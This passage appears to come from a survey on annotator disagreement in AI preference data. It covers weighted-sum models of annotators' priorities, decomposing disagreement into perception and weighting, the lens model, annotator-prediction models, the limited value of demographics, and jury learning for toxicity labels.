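The first effect is too small to distinguish from zero, but this doesn't show that people misreport their priorities, because the single features were mostly poor measures of the attributes. Cautionary phrases, for instance, had almost no relation to how safe people found a response. This is a good reason to fit weights to what annotators perceive rather than to features a computer can count.

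The last measure also has a weakness. It describes a model's general reputation rather than the particular response, and models with a good reputation on one attribute usually had one on all of them. Still, the match was partly specific to the attribute, since the average effect disappeared when the researchers paired each stated priority with opinions about a different attribute.

The survey also left out length, which strongly influenced ratings. Other things being equal, responses one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points on average. The relative importance people gave the seven attributes did not predict how much they rewarded length, but their written comments did. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. To learn how much people care about length,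 researchers should therefore ask about it directly rather than about broad qualities such as helpfulness.

### Real differences that short histories can't recover

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much participants' weights differed, using a statistical model that separates stable differences between people from variation across each person's conversations. The stable differences were statistically clear for five of the 12 text features and largest for length. Measured in standard deviations of a person's ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the standard deviation of that weight across people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about one participant in 11 would favour shorter responses, other things being equal.

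It was almost impossible to tell which participants these were. The researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, and the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.021. Participants had a median of six conversations, far too few to estimate their weights as reliably as JudgeProfile did for AI judges.

A simulation confirmed that, with histories this short, a correlation near zero is no evidence that people share the same weights. When the researchers simulated people who differed as much as their model had estimated, the correlations were between 0.006 and 0.044. Doubling the differences raised them to 0.133 at most.

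The Spearman-Brown formula, which projects how reliability grows with more data, gives a rough idea of how much data would be enough. Given the simulated correlation for length, 0.044, an estimate would need about 60 conversations to reach a reliability of 0.5 and about 250 to reach 0.8. Pairs designed to set length against other considerations should require fewer. Covering many topics would also help, since for most features the weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people.

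Personal information therefore did little to improve predictions. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly. Estimating each person's own weights lowered this by 0.02 percentage points, and adding stated priorities produced no detectable improvement. The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 points, from comments in a participant's other conversations. Switching to a more flexible model that used no personal information added 1.11 points. PRISM-X, which re-recruited 530 of the participants two years later, also found only marginal gains from individual data.

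For developers who have six conversations per person, improving the shared model helps more. But differences in weights may still matter in a particular dispute, even if accounting for them improves accuracy only slightly. People with different weights still agree on every pair where one response is better in all respects, so an average over all pairs understates how much the differences matter when considerations conflict.

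### Rules that a weighted sum misses

A weighted sum assumes that enough of one consideration can always make up for a lack of another, but some people may use simpler rules. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes Take The Best, in which a person goes through the considerations in a fixed order and decides based on the first one that distinguishes the options. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) describes a variant in which a difference counts only if it is large enough to notice.

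Under Tallying, a person counts how many considerations favour each option and ignores the size of the differences. Pan and colleagues found this pattern in six AI judges that were told not to name a winner when criteria conflicted but sometimes did so anyway. In all 577 cases where a judge picked the same response regardless of the order in which the responses were shown, that response was ahead on more criteria.

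Treating a principle as absolute resembles Take The Best, because nothing else counts once the principle applies. Suppose an annotator rejects any response that is more than slightly dangerous, whatever its benefits. In the dosing example, this annotator chooses the referral, as does an annotator who gives danger double weight. The regression will give the absolutist a very large weight on danger, but how large will depend on which pairs are in the data.

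A researcher can distinguish an annotator who gives danger double weight from an absolutist by keeping the danger fixed and increasing the benefits. The dosing advice is 4 points more dangerous than the referral, so double weight lowers its score by 8 points relative to the referral. The first annotator will therefore switch to the dosing advice once its advantages in usefulness and autonomy total more than 8 points, while the absolutist never will. But a response can only be so useful, so an annotator whose weight on danger is too large for any realistic benefit to overcome will make the same choices as an absolutist in practice.

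Buyl and colleagues define a principle as absolute if its supremacy over every other principle is 1. They found no such principle in the human verdicts, but individual annotators may still have had one. Because the verdicts come from many people, a few who set the principle aside could bring its supremacy below 1, as could a single slip or misjudgement by GPT-4o. In a small sample, a principle can also look absolute by chance. One that wins 80% of its conflicts has about a one-in-three chance of winning five out of five.

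A plain weighted sum also leaves out interactions between considerations, such as how danger changes the value of a warning. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) allows for these interactions in its account of how people decide. A regression can include them as extra terms, but each term requires more verdicts from the same person.

Flanigan and Si prove that verdicts on single pairs can't reveal certain priorities about how a system treats people across many cases. In their example, a system will make two decisions, each of which benefits one of two people. Someone cares mostly that the two people receive equal shares, but also slightly favours one of them, who is a relative. When this person is asked about one decision alone, their concern for equality doesn't favour either choice, because the fair choice depends on who benefits from the other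 decision. Only the slight favouritism affects the answer, so the person appears to care only about family.

An annotator who wants an assistant to treat rival politicians alike faces the same problem when judging two jokes about only one of them. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people about such priorities directly. Another option is to show the annotator the assistant's joke about each politician and ask them to judge the two jokes together.

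## Dividing one disagreement among its sources

In each version of the dosing example, the two groups differed in only one way. Real annotators may differ both in how much danger they see in a response and in how much weight they give it. An analyst who has estimated both can work out how much each difference contributes to the disagreement by swapping the annotators' perceptions or weights and recalculating their scores.

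### Exchanging perceptions and weights

In an invented example, annotators A and B compare responses X and Y on usefulness and caution. Both see X as 1 point more useful than Y, but A sees it as 1 point less cautious and B as 2 points less cautious. A weights usefulness at 0.7 and caution at 0.3, while B weights them at 0.4 and 0.6. Each annotator's score is the weighted sum of the point differences, and a positive score means a preference for X.

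| | With A's perceptions (+1, −1) | With B's perceptions (+1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| With A's weights (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 |
| With B's weights (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 |

The annotators' actual scores are 0.4 for A, who prefers X, and −0.8 for B, who prefers Y. We can divide the 1.2-point gap by replacing A's perceptions and weights with B's, one at a time. Changing the perceptions first lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.1, so perception accounts for 0.3 points and the weights for the other 0.9. Changing the weights first lowers it from 0.4 to −0.2, so each accounts for 0.6. The order matters because the extra point of missing caution lowers the score by 0.3 at A's weight and by 0.6 at B's.

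There is no reason to prefer either order, so it makes sense to average them, which assigns 0.45 points to perception and 0.75 to weights. The same result comes from

$$V_A - V_B = \sum_k \bar w_k\,(d_{Ak} - d_{Bk}) + \sum_k \bar d_k\,(w_{Ak} - w_{Bk})$$

where $\bar w_k$ and $\bar d_k$ are the averages of the two annotators' weights and perceptions. The first sum is the share due to perception and the second is the share due to weights.

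Perception accounts for more than a third of the gap, but it doesn't determine either person's verdict. If A and B exchanged perceptions, their scores would be 0.1 and −0.2, and both would keep their verdicts. Exchanging weights instead would reverse both verdicts. Settling how cautious X is would therefore bring their scores closer, but they would still disagree.

Whether a verdict reverses is also a more robust result than the size of a share. Greater consistency alone could double all of B's fitted weights, which would widen the gap to 2 points but wouldn't change the sign of any score in the table.

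The swap is arithmetic and may not predict what a person would do. If A came to see X as B does, A might also start to care more about caution. A similar problem affects the swaps among AI judges described earlier. Cao and colleagues took all their replacement weights from one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and note that the results depend on how different the donor model is and how well the borrowed part fits the part that stays.

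### A consideration that only one annotator counts

Now suppose B also counts brevity, with a weight of 0.5, and A doesn't. Both can see that X is 1 point less brief than Y. B's score falls to −1.3 and the gap grows to 1.7 points, 0.5 of which comes from B counting brevity. If A began to count it at B's weight, A's score would fall from 0.4 to −0.1 and A would switch to Y, so drawing A's attention to brevity might end the dispute.

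An analyst whose list contains only usefulness and caution would miss this and would also get B's weights wrong. Suppose that across the pairs B judged, each extra point of usefulness tends to come with 0.6 points less brevity, whatever the level of caution. B's dislike of long responses will then look like indifference to useful ones. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, gives a formula for the weight that a regression returns when it omits a variable:

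$$b_1 = (\beta_1 + \beta_2\gamma)\,\sqrt{\frac{3.29}{3.29 + \beta_2^2\,v}}$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the true weight on a listed consideration, $\beta_2$ is the true weight on the omitted one, and $\gamma$ is how much the omitted consideration changes with each point of the listed one. The variance of the logistic noise is 3.29, and $v$ is the variance in the omitted consideration that the listed ones can't predict.

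The part in brackets changes B's weight on usefulness from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.1. The weight on caution stays at 0.6, so B appears to give caution six times the weight of usefulness, when the true ratio is 1.5. If we set the square root aside for now, the omission changes the division of the gap as follows.

| Source of the gap | With brevity on the list | With brevity left off |
|---|---|---|
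| Perception of caution | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Weights on usefulness and caution | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Counting brevity | 0.50 | not measured |
| Unexplained | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.70 | 1.70 |

More than half of the effect of brevity now appears as a difference in trade-offs. The analyst would conclude that B cares little about usefulness, and would have no reason to ask A about brevity.

The square root shrinks every fitted weight towards zero, even when the omitted consideration is unrelated to the listed ones. In simulations, Mood set the true weight on a listed variable to 1 and left out an unrelated one. The average estimate was 0.95 when the omitted variable's weight was 0.5, 0.84 when it was 1, and 0.61 when it was 2. All the weights shrink by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. In *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, Cramer (2005) also found in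 simulations that the shrinkage doesn't carry over to a variable's estimated effect on the outcome. An analyst could therefore compare how much one more point of caution changes each annotator's chance of choosing a response.

Leaving a consideration off the list is therefore fairly harmless when comparing ratios if it is unrelated to the listed ones, but it can change the diagnosis if it is correlated with them. If adding a consideration that someone mentioned in their open-ended reasons changes the ratios between the other weights, the shorter list was misleading.

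### Hammond's lens model

The swap explains one disputed pair. Psychologists have long used the lens model to compare two people over a whole series of judgements. In this model, people judge something they can't observe directly, such as how ill a patient is, from cues such as symptoms. Hammond proposed in 1965 that two people whose interests don't clash could still come into conflict because they relied on the cues differently. An analyst can compare the two people with each other even when there is no correct answer.

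AI researchers have recently begun to use this approach. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) draws on it to explain why annotators with the same instructions can still disagree about a model's outputs. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses it to compare how organisations and language models weight the same cues.

The analyst has both people rate the same cases on a numerical scale and fits a linear regression to each person's ratings. The fitted regression represents that person's policy, meaning how they turn cues into a judgement. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, a review of this research, give the equation that splits the agreement between the two:

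$$r = G\,R_1 R_2 + C\sqrt{1-R_1^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_2^2}$$

The agreement, $r$, is the correlation between the two people's ratings. $R_1$ is the correlation between the first person's ratings and the ratings their own policy predicts, so it measures how consistently they apply the policy. $R_2$ is the same measure for the second person. $G$ is the correlation between the two policies' predictions, which measures how similar the policies are. $C$ is the correlation between the two people's residuals, the parts of their ratings that the policies don't predict.

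If two people have identical policies, a consistency of 0.8 each and unrelated residuals, their ratings correlate at only 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If their ratings follow a bell curve centred on no preference, they would favour different responses in about 28% of pairs. Dhami and Olsson call this false disagreement, because the two people agree in principle and differ only in practice. Inconsistency can also produce false agreement, in which people with different policies happen to reach the same judgement.

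Two perfectly consistent people whose policies correlate at 0.64 would show the same agreement, so the analyst also needs to know how consistent each person is. When the residuals are unrelated, dividing the agreement by $R_1R_2$ gives the similarity of the policies. If each person had a consistency of 0.9, an agreement of 0.64 would imply a similarity of 0.79, so some of the disagreement would come from a real difference in policy.

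Related residuals complicate this. If both people take into account something that isn't among the cues, $C$ will be above zero. With consistencies of 0.8, a $C$ of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18, raising agreement from 0.64 to 0.82. Dhami and Olsson warn that $C$ is hard to interpret, since it may also reflect cues that people use in ways a linear regression can't capture. For example, someone might welcome caution up to a point and then find it tiresome.

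A more basic limitation for annotation is that the equation has no term for perception. It assumes that both people start from the same cue values, which is true of commuters reading a fare but not of annotators. If the analyst uses the average of everyone's ratings as the cues, an annotator who sees twice as much danger in everything will seem to give danger more weight, and one who sees danger where others don't will seem inconsistent.

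The seven students who compared short stories illustrate the second case. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports that six of the seven students' choices on at least one quality, such as authenticity, matched their own overall preferences well (kappa between 0.47 and 0.83). The paper treats this as a sign of internal consistency, although a halo effect could also produce it. But the students hardly agreed about which story had more of each quality, so an analyst who predicted their preferences from average ratings could easily have mistaken them for careless readers. A retest would help avoid that mistake.

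### Why conflict outlasted differences in policy

In the standard experiment on the lens model, researchers train two people to solve the same kind of problem using different cues, then bring them together without telling them that their policies differ. For each problem, each person judges alone, and then they tell each other their answers. If they disagree, they discuss the problem until they reach a joint answer, and then each privately reconsiders. In some versions, they also learn the correct answer.

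Dhami and Olsson report that participants' policies became more alike, but their disagreement shrank little because they also became less consistent. Berndt Brehmer, who ran many of these experiments, found that people gave up their old policy faster than they learned to apply a new one. In an invented example, if the similarity of two people's policies rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while each person's consistency falls from 0.95 to 0.7, their agreement barely changes, from 0.45 to 0.44. Someone who looked only at their answers would conclude that the discussion had no effect.

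People also agreed less on harder tasks, where the cues predicted the correct answer less reliably, mainly because they became less consistent. A 1983 experiment by Holzworth found more agreement on predictable tasks but no difference in how similar people's policies were. Having a third person mediate affected neither agreement nor policy similarity.

These participants had only just learned the policies they were giving up, so they may have been less steady than annotators who bring their own views. The study in McCarthy (1977), *Some Situational Factors Improving Cognitive Conflict Reduction and Interpersonal Understanding*, was closer to annotation. Participants already held opposing views, never learned a correct answer, and could discuss freely without having to agree on a joint judgement. Their conflict fell considerably, and most of the agreement lasted when they judged privately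 afterwards. McCarthy blames the poor results of earlier experiments on feedback about the correct answer, which led people to adapt to the task instead of to each other. All the policies in the study happened to be linear, so the result may not extend to people who follow more complicated rules.

Even so, according to Dhami and Olsson, consistency had more influence than similarity on how far McCarthy's participants agreed at first, and the two became equally important as the policies converged. In another study from 1977, Summers and colleagues randomly paired people's judgements about solutions to social problems, without any training or discussion. The policies were very similar, and lower consistency limited agreement. So inconsistency can limit agreement even when people haven't learned an artificial policy in a laboratory.

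An intervention can also affect consistency without affecting similarity. Sengupta and Te'eni (1993) gave some groups feedback on the policies their members were using. The feedback made people more consistent, but their judgements converged no more than those of groups without it. To find out whether a discussion changed anyone's priorities, an analyst should therefore estimate both consistency and similarity before and after it, rather than rely on how often people agree.

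### When to report "cannot tell"

Sometimes the data can't support any division of a disagreement, most obviously when considerations rise and fall together. In the earlier example, A weights usefulness at 0.7 and caution at 0.3, while B weights them at 0.4 and 0.6. If A and B perceived every response alike, their policies would correlate at 0.84 when usefulness and caution vary equally and independently across the pairs. If more useful responses were usually more cautious too, with a correlation of 0.8, the policies would correlate at 0.98, because almost any positive weights would favour the same response. If more useful responses were usually less cautious, with a correlation of −0.8, the policies would correlate at only 0.15.

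A and B have the same weights throughout, so the similarity of two policies depends on the items as well as the people. In a 1975 experiment by Brehmer, people agreed more when the cues were correlated, even though their policies had converged less. High agreement on such items doesn't show whether annotators make the same trade-offs, so an analyst should collect pairs in which the considerations conflict.

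When an annotator has judged few conflicts, their weights may be too uncertain for the swap. In the illustration, A's weights gave a score of only 0.1 on B's perceptions. The score is positive because A gives caution 0.43 times the weight of usefulness, and it would be negative if that ratio were above 0.5. If A's verdicts on other pairs only narrow the ratio to between 0.3 and 0.7, the analyst can't tell whether A would still prefer X after seeing it as B does. Ranges this wide are likely to be common, since the MultiPref raters described earlier had fewer than three conflicts each on average. The safest course is to repeat the swap with every set of weights that fits the annotator's verdicts, and to name a cause only if the conclusion stays the same.

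Even large samples can leave weights unreliable. When Cao and colleagues estimated AI judges' weights separately within each of their 17 datasets, the split-half reliability ranged from 0.19 to 0.78. It was lowest for a dataset with 807 pairs, far more than most annotators judge, although the researchers were estimating 87 weights at once. For people with only a few conversations each, as in PRISM, the estimates from two halves of a person's data barely matched.

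Noisy estimates make the division biased as well as imprecise, because two sets of fitted weights will differ even when the true weights are the same. The swap will then attribute part of the gap to a difference in weights that doesn't exist. To measure this effect, the analyst can simulate two annotators with identical weights, give them the real annotators' perceptions and consistency, and fit their weights from the same number of verdicts. If the simulated pair's fitted weights often differ as much as the real pair's, the analyst should report "cannot tell" for the weights. The finding on perception may still stand, since anchored ratings can show that B sees X as less cautious than A does even if the analyst can't tell whether that decided B's verdict.

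## Modelling individual annotators and composing juries

To measure how much each source contributes to a disagreement, researchers need ratings of each consideration and many verdicts from each annotator. Most datasets have neither, and record only who gave which label and sometimes a few facts about each annotator, such as age or education. Researchers have mostly used such data to build annotator models, which predict how a particular annotator would label a new item. A developer can then decide whose predicted judgements of a new response should count.

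### Error models that infer one true label

The oldest design treats disagreement as error. In the model that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, every item has one true label that nobody observes, and each annotator has fixed rates of mistaking one label for another. Annotators make their mistakes independently. The probability that an item's true label is $t$ is then

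$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j \theta_j(l_j \mid t)$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common label $t$ is, $l_j$ is the label annotator $j$ gave, and $\theta_j(l_j \mid t)$ is the probability that $j$ gives that label when the truth is $t$.

Suppose harmful and harmless responses are equally common. An annotator who is right 90% of the time calls a response harmful, and two who are right 60% of the time call it harmless. Multiplying the probabilities of the three labels gives 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the response is harmful and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is harmless. The probability that the response is harmful is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, so the more reliable annotator outweighs the other two.

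Nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the method estimates them from the labels. It can start by treating the majority vote as the truth and counting how often each annotator departs from it. It then uses those rates to re-estimate the probable true labels, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

This works well for slips, but it treats a consistent minority's different standard as error. Suppose seven strict annotators and three permissive ones label 100 responses. All ten agree that 30 are harmful and 40 are harmless, but only the strict ones call the other 30 harmful. The model will treat the strict labels as correct and estimate that the permissive annotators miss half of the 60 harmful responses. It will then give their votes less weight, even if all three would give the same answers on a retest.

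If three people each missed half of the 60 harmful responses independently, all three would miss only about an eighth of them, or seven or eight. In the example, all three miss the same 30. This much overlap suggests that they share a view or misread the instructions in the same way. Some later models allow for shared patterns. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Venanzi and colleagues that sorts annotators into communities, but the model still estimates each annotator's reliability and one true label per item.

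### A separate output for each annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran use a model that predicts each annotator's label separately, rather than assuming a single true label. They point out that a majority vote can label one of two similar sentences as hate speech and the other as harmless, and that an annotator's judgements of different items are often correlated.

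In the version that later studies use most, a language model turns a text $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, which is the same for everyone. Each annotator $j$ then has their own output layer:

$$P_j(\text{label} \mid x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_j\,h(x) + b_j\big)$$

The weights $W_j$ determine how the features of the text affect this annotator's label, $b_j$ captures how readily the annotator uses each label regardless of the text, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts each annotator's output layer using only the texts they labelled, but adjusts $h(x)$ using everyone's labels. A developer can take the majority of the predicted labels or use their spread to predict disagreement. The design matched or beat the alternatives on seven subjective tasks, and its measure of uncertainty tracked real disagreement better than the usual ones.

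The design assumes that each person's labels follow a pattern that carries over to new texts, so it can't predict someone who answers at random. $W_j$ also doesn't isolate trade-off weights, even though the formula looks much like the weighted sum from the dosing example. Because $h(x)$ is the same for everyone, every difference between annotators has to go into their output layers. Someone who perceives twice as much danger and someone who gives danger double weight would end up with the same layer.

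Many annotators also label too few texts to train a layer of their own. Belay and colleagues mention an emotion dataset whose annotators each labelled between three and 4,800 texts. They instead group annotators who tend to agree and train one output per group. For a dataset of messages in Nigerian Pidgin, they sorted 11 annotators into three groups. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, grouping gave better results than majority voting or modelling each person. But they scored the predictions against majority labels, so the improvement doesn't show that groups preserve minority views.

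### Showing a language model someone's past labels

A language model can also predict a person's next label from examples of their earlier ones. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, put a description of the task into the prompt, followed by a few facts about the annotator, as many of the annotator's past labels as would fit (about 16 to 35, depending on the dataset), and the new item. They then read off the probability the model assigned to each possible answer.

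The model was first trained on more than 40 datasets where answers vary or are uncertain, and then on the dataset at hand. Each training example contained only one person's labels, so the model practised inferring a pattern from a few cases. This approach assumes that a couple of dozen labels are enough to show how someone judges. Its advantage is that a new annotator only needs to label some items, because there is no separate output layer to train for each person.

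### How predictable individual labels are

LeWiDi-2025, the third Learning With Disagreements competition, compared many of these methods on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four datasets. The table shows the error in predicting individual annotators' labels. For irony and inference, the error is the share of predictions that were wrong. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which annotators rated on a scale, it is the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings, as a share of the scale's range.

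| Task | Annotators | Always guessing the commonest label | Sorensen and Choi | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply ironic? | 506 | 31.6% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| How sarcastic is the reply? | 872 | 23.9% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 4 | 36.2% | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 4 | 34.5% | 27.0% | 12.4% |

Sorensen and Choi won overall, but on irony they barely improved on a guess that ignores both the annotator and the text. No other team did significantly better than that guess. Predictions were much more accurate on the last two tasks, where four people had each labelled hundreds of items and written explanations, but these two tests had only 50 items each, so the scores are less certain.

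A model cannot score perfectly because people contradict themselves. If annotators report their own view correctly 85% of the time, even a model that predicts each view correctly will get about 15% of their labels wrong. To judge how much models could still improve on irony, one would need to know how often those 506 annotators would repeat their answers.

Annotators' past labels improved the model's predictions more than demographic facts did. When Sorensen and Choi gave the model only one past label per annotator, the error rose from 15.6% to 18.5% on sarcasm and from 11.9% to 21.6% on paraphrases. Leaving out the demographic facts raised the error on irony by 0.6 points and made no detectable difference elsewhere. Larger models did better in Sorensen and Choi's tests of untrained models, so current models may improve on these figures.

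Some of this success comes from copying how people use a scale. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), who came second, gave language models ten past labels per annotator in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*. One of the four paraphrase annotators used the rating 0 far more often than the others, for question pairs that the others rated below zero. The models imitated this habit and never predicted a 0 for two annotators who rarely used it. This makes the predictions accurate, but it doesn't show whether the annotators perceived the questions differently.

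The models were weaker on items that looked simple, where they tended to predict that everyone would agree. Ignatev and colleagues give the example of a post about the days when a person could live on a few small coins, to which another user replied, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators found the reply ironic.

More recent work suggests that the people who disagree most are the hardest to predict. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods on 46 datasets. For each standard deviation that an annotator's disagreement with others was above average, the squared error rose by 2.5% of the squared range of the scale. On a 100-point scale, one standard deviation would raise a typical error of 30 points to about 34. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which studied how people label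 the logical links between passages, likewise found that models did notably worse on annotators who often departed from the majority. It also reports that prediction is particularly hard when annotators are inconsistent on difficult cases.

Annotator models are least reliable for the people whose disagreement most needs explaining. A model may predict an annotator's labels poorly because they hold a rare but stable view or because they answer erratically. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking the annotator to label the same items again, but not from the prediction error alone.

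Lowmanstone and colleagues also found that the methods predicted people who had supplied many labels no better than people who had supplied few. This seems to contradict Sorensen and Choi, who saw accuracy fall when they took labels away from the same people. Sorensen and Choi's result is better evidence that past labels help, because Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people, who may differ in other ways. Lowmanstone and colleagues didn't include language models prompted with past labels, because early trials were expensive and brought no improvement.

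### What demographics add

If age, gender or education explained how people label, a developer could predict a new annotator's views from a short questionnaire. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people, about 22 labels each. They took the model with one output layer per annotator and added a layer for each demographic group, such as people aged 25 to 34. As a control, they also shuffled people among the groups at random, because the added layers might have improved predictions simply by making the model larger.

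Information about annotators' real groups did not help the model predict their labels. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the model's F1 score for women's labels was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with shuffled groups. None of the differences for gender, age, education or sexual orientation was statistically significant. The ecological fallacy in the paper's title is the mistake of inferring what individuals do from what their group does on average. Groups may differ on average while their members vary so much that knowing someone's group doesn't improve predictions already based on that person's own labels.

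The study tested one attribute at a time, and a combination of attributes might be more informative. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model on age, gender, race and education together. They used 147,297 labels from 2,614 people on five tasks, including rating how offensive, polite or safe a text is. The model received the text alone, the text with the annotator's attributes, the text with the annotator's ID number, or all three.

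The attributes somewhat improved predictions of how annotators in the training data would label new texts, and the ID number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the ID number alone. The attributes hardly helped predict the labels of annotators who were not in the training data. If the model had learned how attributes relate to judgements, its predictions for these new annotators should have improved too.

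The likely explanation is that the attributes were identifying individual annotators. The sentiment data included 86 white women in their fifties with some college education, but only one Black woman in her eighties who had not finished high school. A rare combination like hers identifies one person, and the model can associate that person's labelling habits with it. Attributes improved predictions most for people with unique combinations and did not consistently improve them for people with common ones.

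Other results suggest that annotators' attributes do help. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which adding attributes to the text improved predictions and adding ID numbers made them worse. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, returned to the toxicity data that Orlikowski and colleagues used in 2023. They combined many attributes and trained the model to give similar representations to people who label alike. Their F1 score on this data was 64.5, compared with 54.3 for a model with one output per annotator. On a hate speech dataset, it was 72.5, compared with 60.8. They argue that Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit in 2023 because 20-odd labels are too few to train an output layer for each person.

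That criticism is fair for the 2023 design, but it doesn't apply to the 2025 study, which used no personal output layers. The gains also shrink in a closer comparison. When Zhang and Çöltekin used a different language model to encode the texts, a version with no information about annotators scored 61.3 on toxicity and 70.2 on hate speech, while their own method scored 64.5 and 71.0. At least 1,765 of the 2,656 annotators in the toxicity test also had labels in the training data, so rare combinations of attributes could again have identified individual annotators. A test on new annotators, or against a model with ID numbers, would help show whether they did.

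For now, a developer who wants to predict someone's labels should collect some of their labels rather than their demographic details.

### How jury learning reaches a verdict

Even after a model predicts every annotator's label, someone still has to choose which label to use. Jury learning makes that choice explicit by predicting the labels of chosen annotators, in chosen proportions, and combining them into a verdict. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Jury Learning*, using 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. When they counted any rating of 1 or more as "toxic", annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

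The first step is to build a model, similar to a film recommendation system, that predicts how a particular annotator would rate a comment. It combines numerical descriptions of the comment, the annotator, and the groups the annotator belongs to. A film service can use other viewers' ratings of the same film, but nobody has rated a new comment, so the model has to use ratings of similar comments.

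Next, a developer specifies who should sit in each of the jury's seats, of which there are usually 12. One seat might go to a conservative man and another to a Black woman. Some seats can depend on the topic, so that women get more of them when a comment concerns women's rights. The system draws annotators from the dataset who match each description and averages their predicted ratings. Because the jurors are real people, the developer can see how much each one differs from the rest of their group.

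A single jury might happen to contain unusual people, so the system draws many juries to the same specification (100 in the evaluation). The verdict is the median of the juries' averages, which is why the method is called median of means. Suppose five juries average 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 2.0. The median is 0.9, so the comment counts as not toxic. The mean is 1.1, so one unusual jury would have made the comment count as toxic. The system also reports how the juries split, here three to two. The median protects the verdict from a few bad predictions, but not from an error that affects most jurors.

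Finally, the system can search for the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict. Let $p_k$ be the number of seats group $k$ has now, $p_k^*$ the number it would have in the alternative jury, and $s_k$ the group's predicted rating. To turn a "not toxic" verdict into a "toxic" one, the system solves

$$\min_{p^*} \sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k p_k^* = 12, \quad \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k^* s_k > 1$$

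with no group holding fewer than zero seats. Suppose younger users hold eight seats with a predicted rating of 0.6, and older users hold four with a rating of 1.6. The average is 0.93, which is not toxic. Moving one seat from the younger to the older users raises it to 1.02, so the verdict depends on a single seat. If both groups' ratings were below 1, no division of seats between them could reverse the verdict, and the developer would know that these two groups don't divide on whether to call the comment toxic.

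### Juries chosen by content moderators

Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on 5,000 new comments. An ordinary classifier, which predicts one rating per comment for everyone, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. A version of their model that used only people's group memberships missed by 0.81, and the full model missed by 0.61. Group memberships helped a little and individual histories helped much more, broadly as Orlikowski and colleagues found. Errors partly cancel out when ratings are averaged across a jury. On 550 comments with ten ratings each, the model's predicted average was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

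The ordinary classifier was much less accurate for some groups than for others. Its predictions were off by 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the jury model.

The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to each compose a 12-seat jury for an imaginary platform. Moderators could specify gender, race and political affiliation. The analysis excludes two who had used "other" to mean "anyone". The juries of the remaining 16 gave non-white people 2.9 times the share they had among the original annotators, and non-binary people 31.5 times. For the jurors they chose, the jury model's average error was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the ordinary classifier.

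On average, the moderators' juries changed 13.6% of the classifications. Most of the changes were to divisive comments. Annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose classification changed and 37.2% of the time about the others.

The moderators' choice of jurors probably does not explain all the changes, because the comparison also replaced one kind of model with another. A jury with the same make-up as the original annotators would probably have changed some classifications too, since the jury model and the ordinary classifier make different predictions even for those annotators. Isolating the effect of composition would require running such a jury and counting only the changes beyond those it produced. The result still shows that a developer who adopts jury learning can expect a noticeable share of decisions to change, though whether the new decisions are better depends on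 whether the moderators chose the right people.

### Jurors who agree for different reasons

Jury learning can show that older users would call a comment toxic and younger users would not, but it can't show why. In the dosing example, annotators could choose the referral because they didn't consider autonomy, because they thought the danger was twice as great, or because they gave danger twice as much weight. A jury with one annotator of each kind will produce three votes for the referral. But a reminder about autonomy might change the first annotator's vote and evidence about the dose might change the second's, while neither is likely to change the third's.

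The search for the smallest change in composition has the same limitation. It shows how many jurors the developer would have to replace to change the verdict, but not what would persuade the existing jurors.

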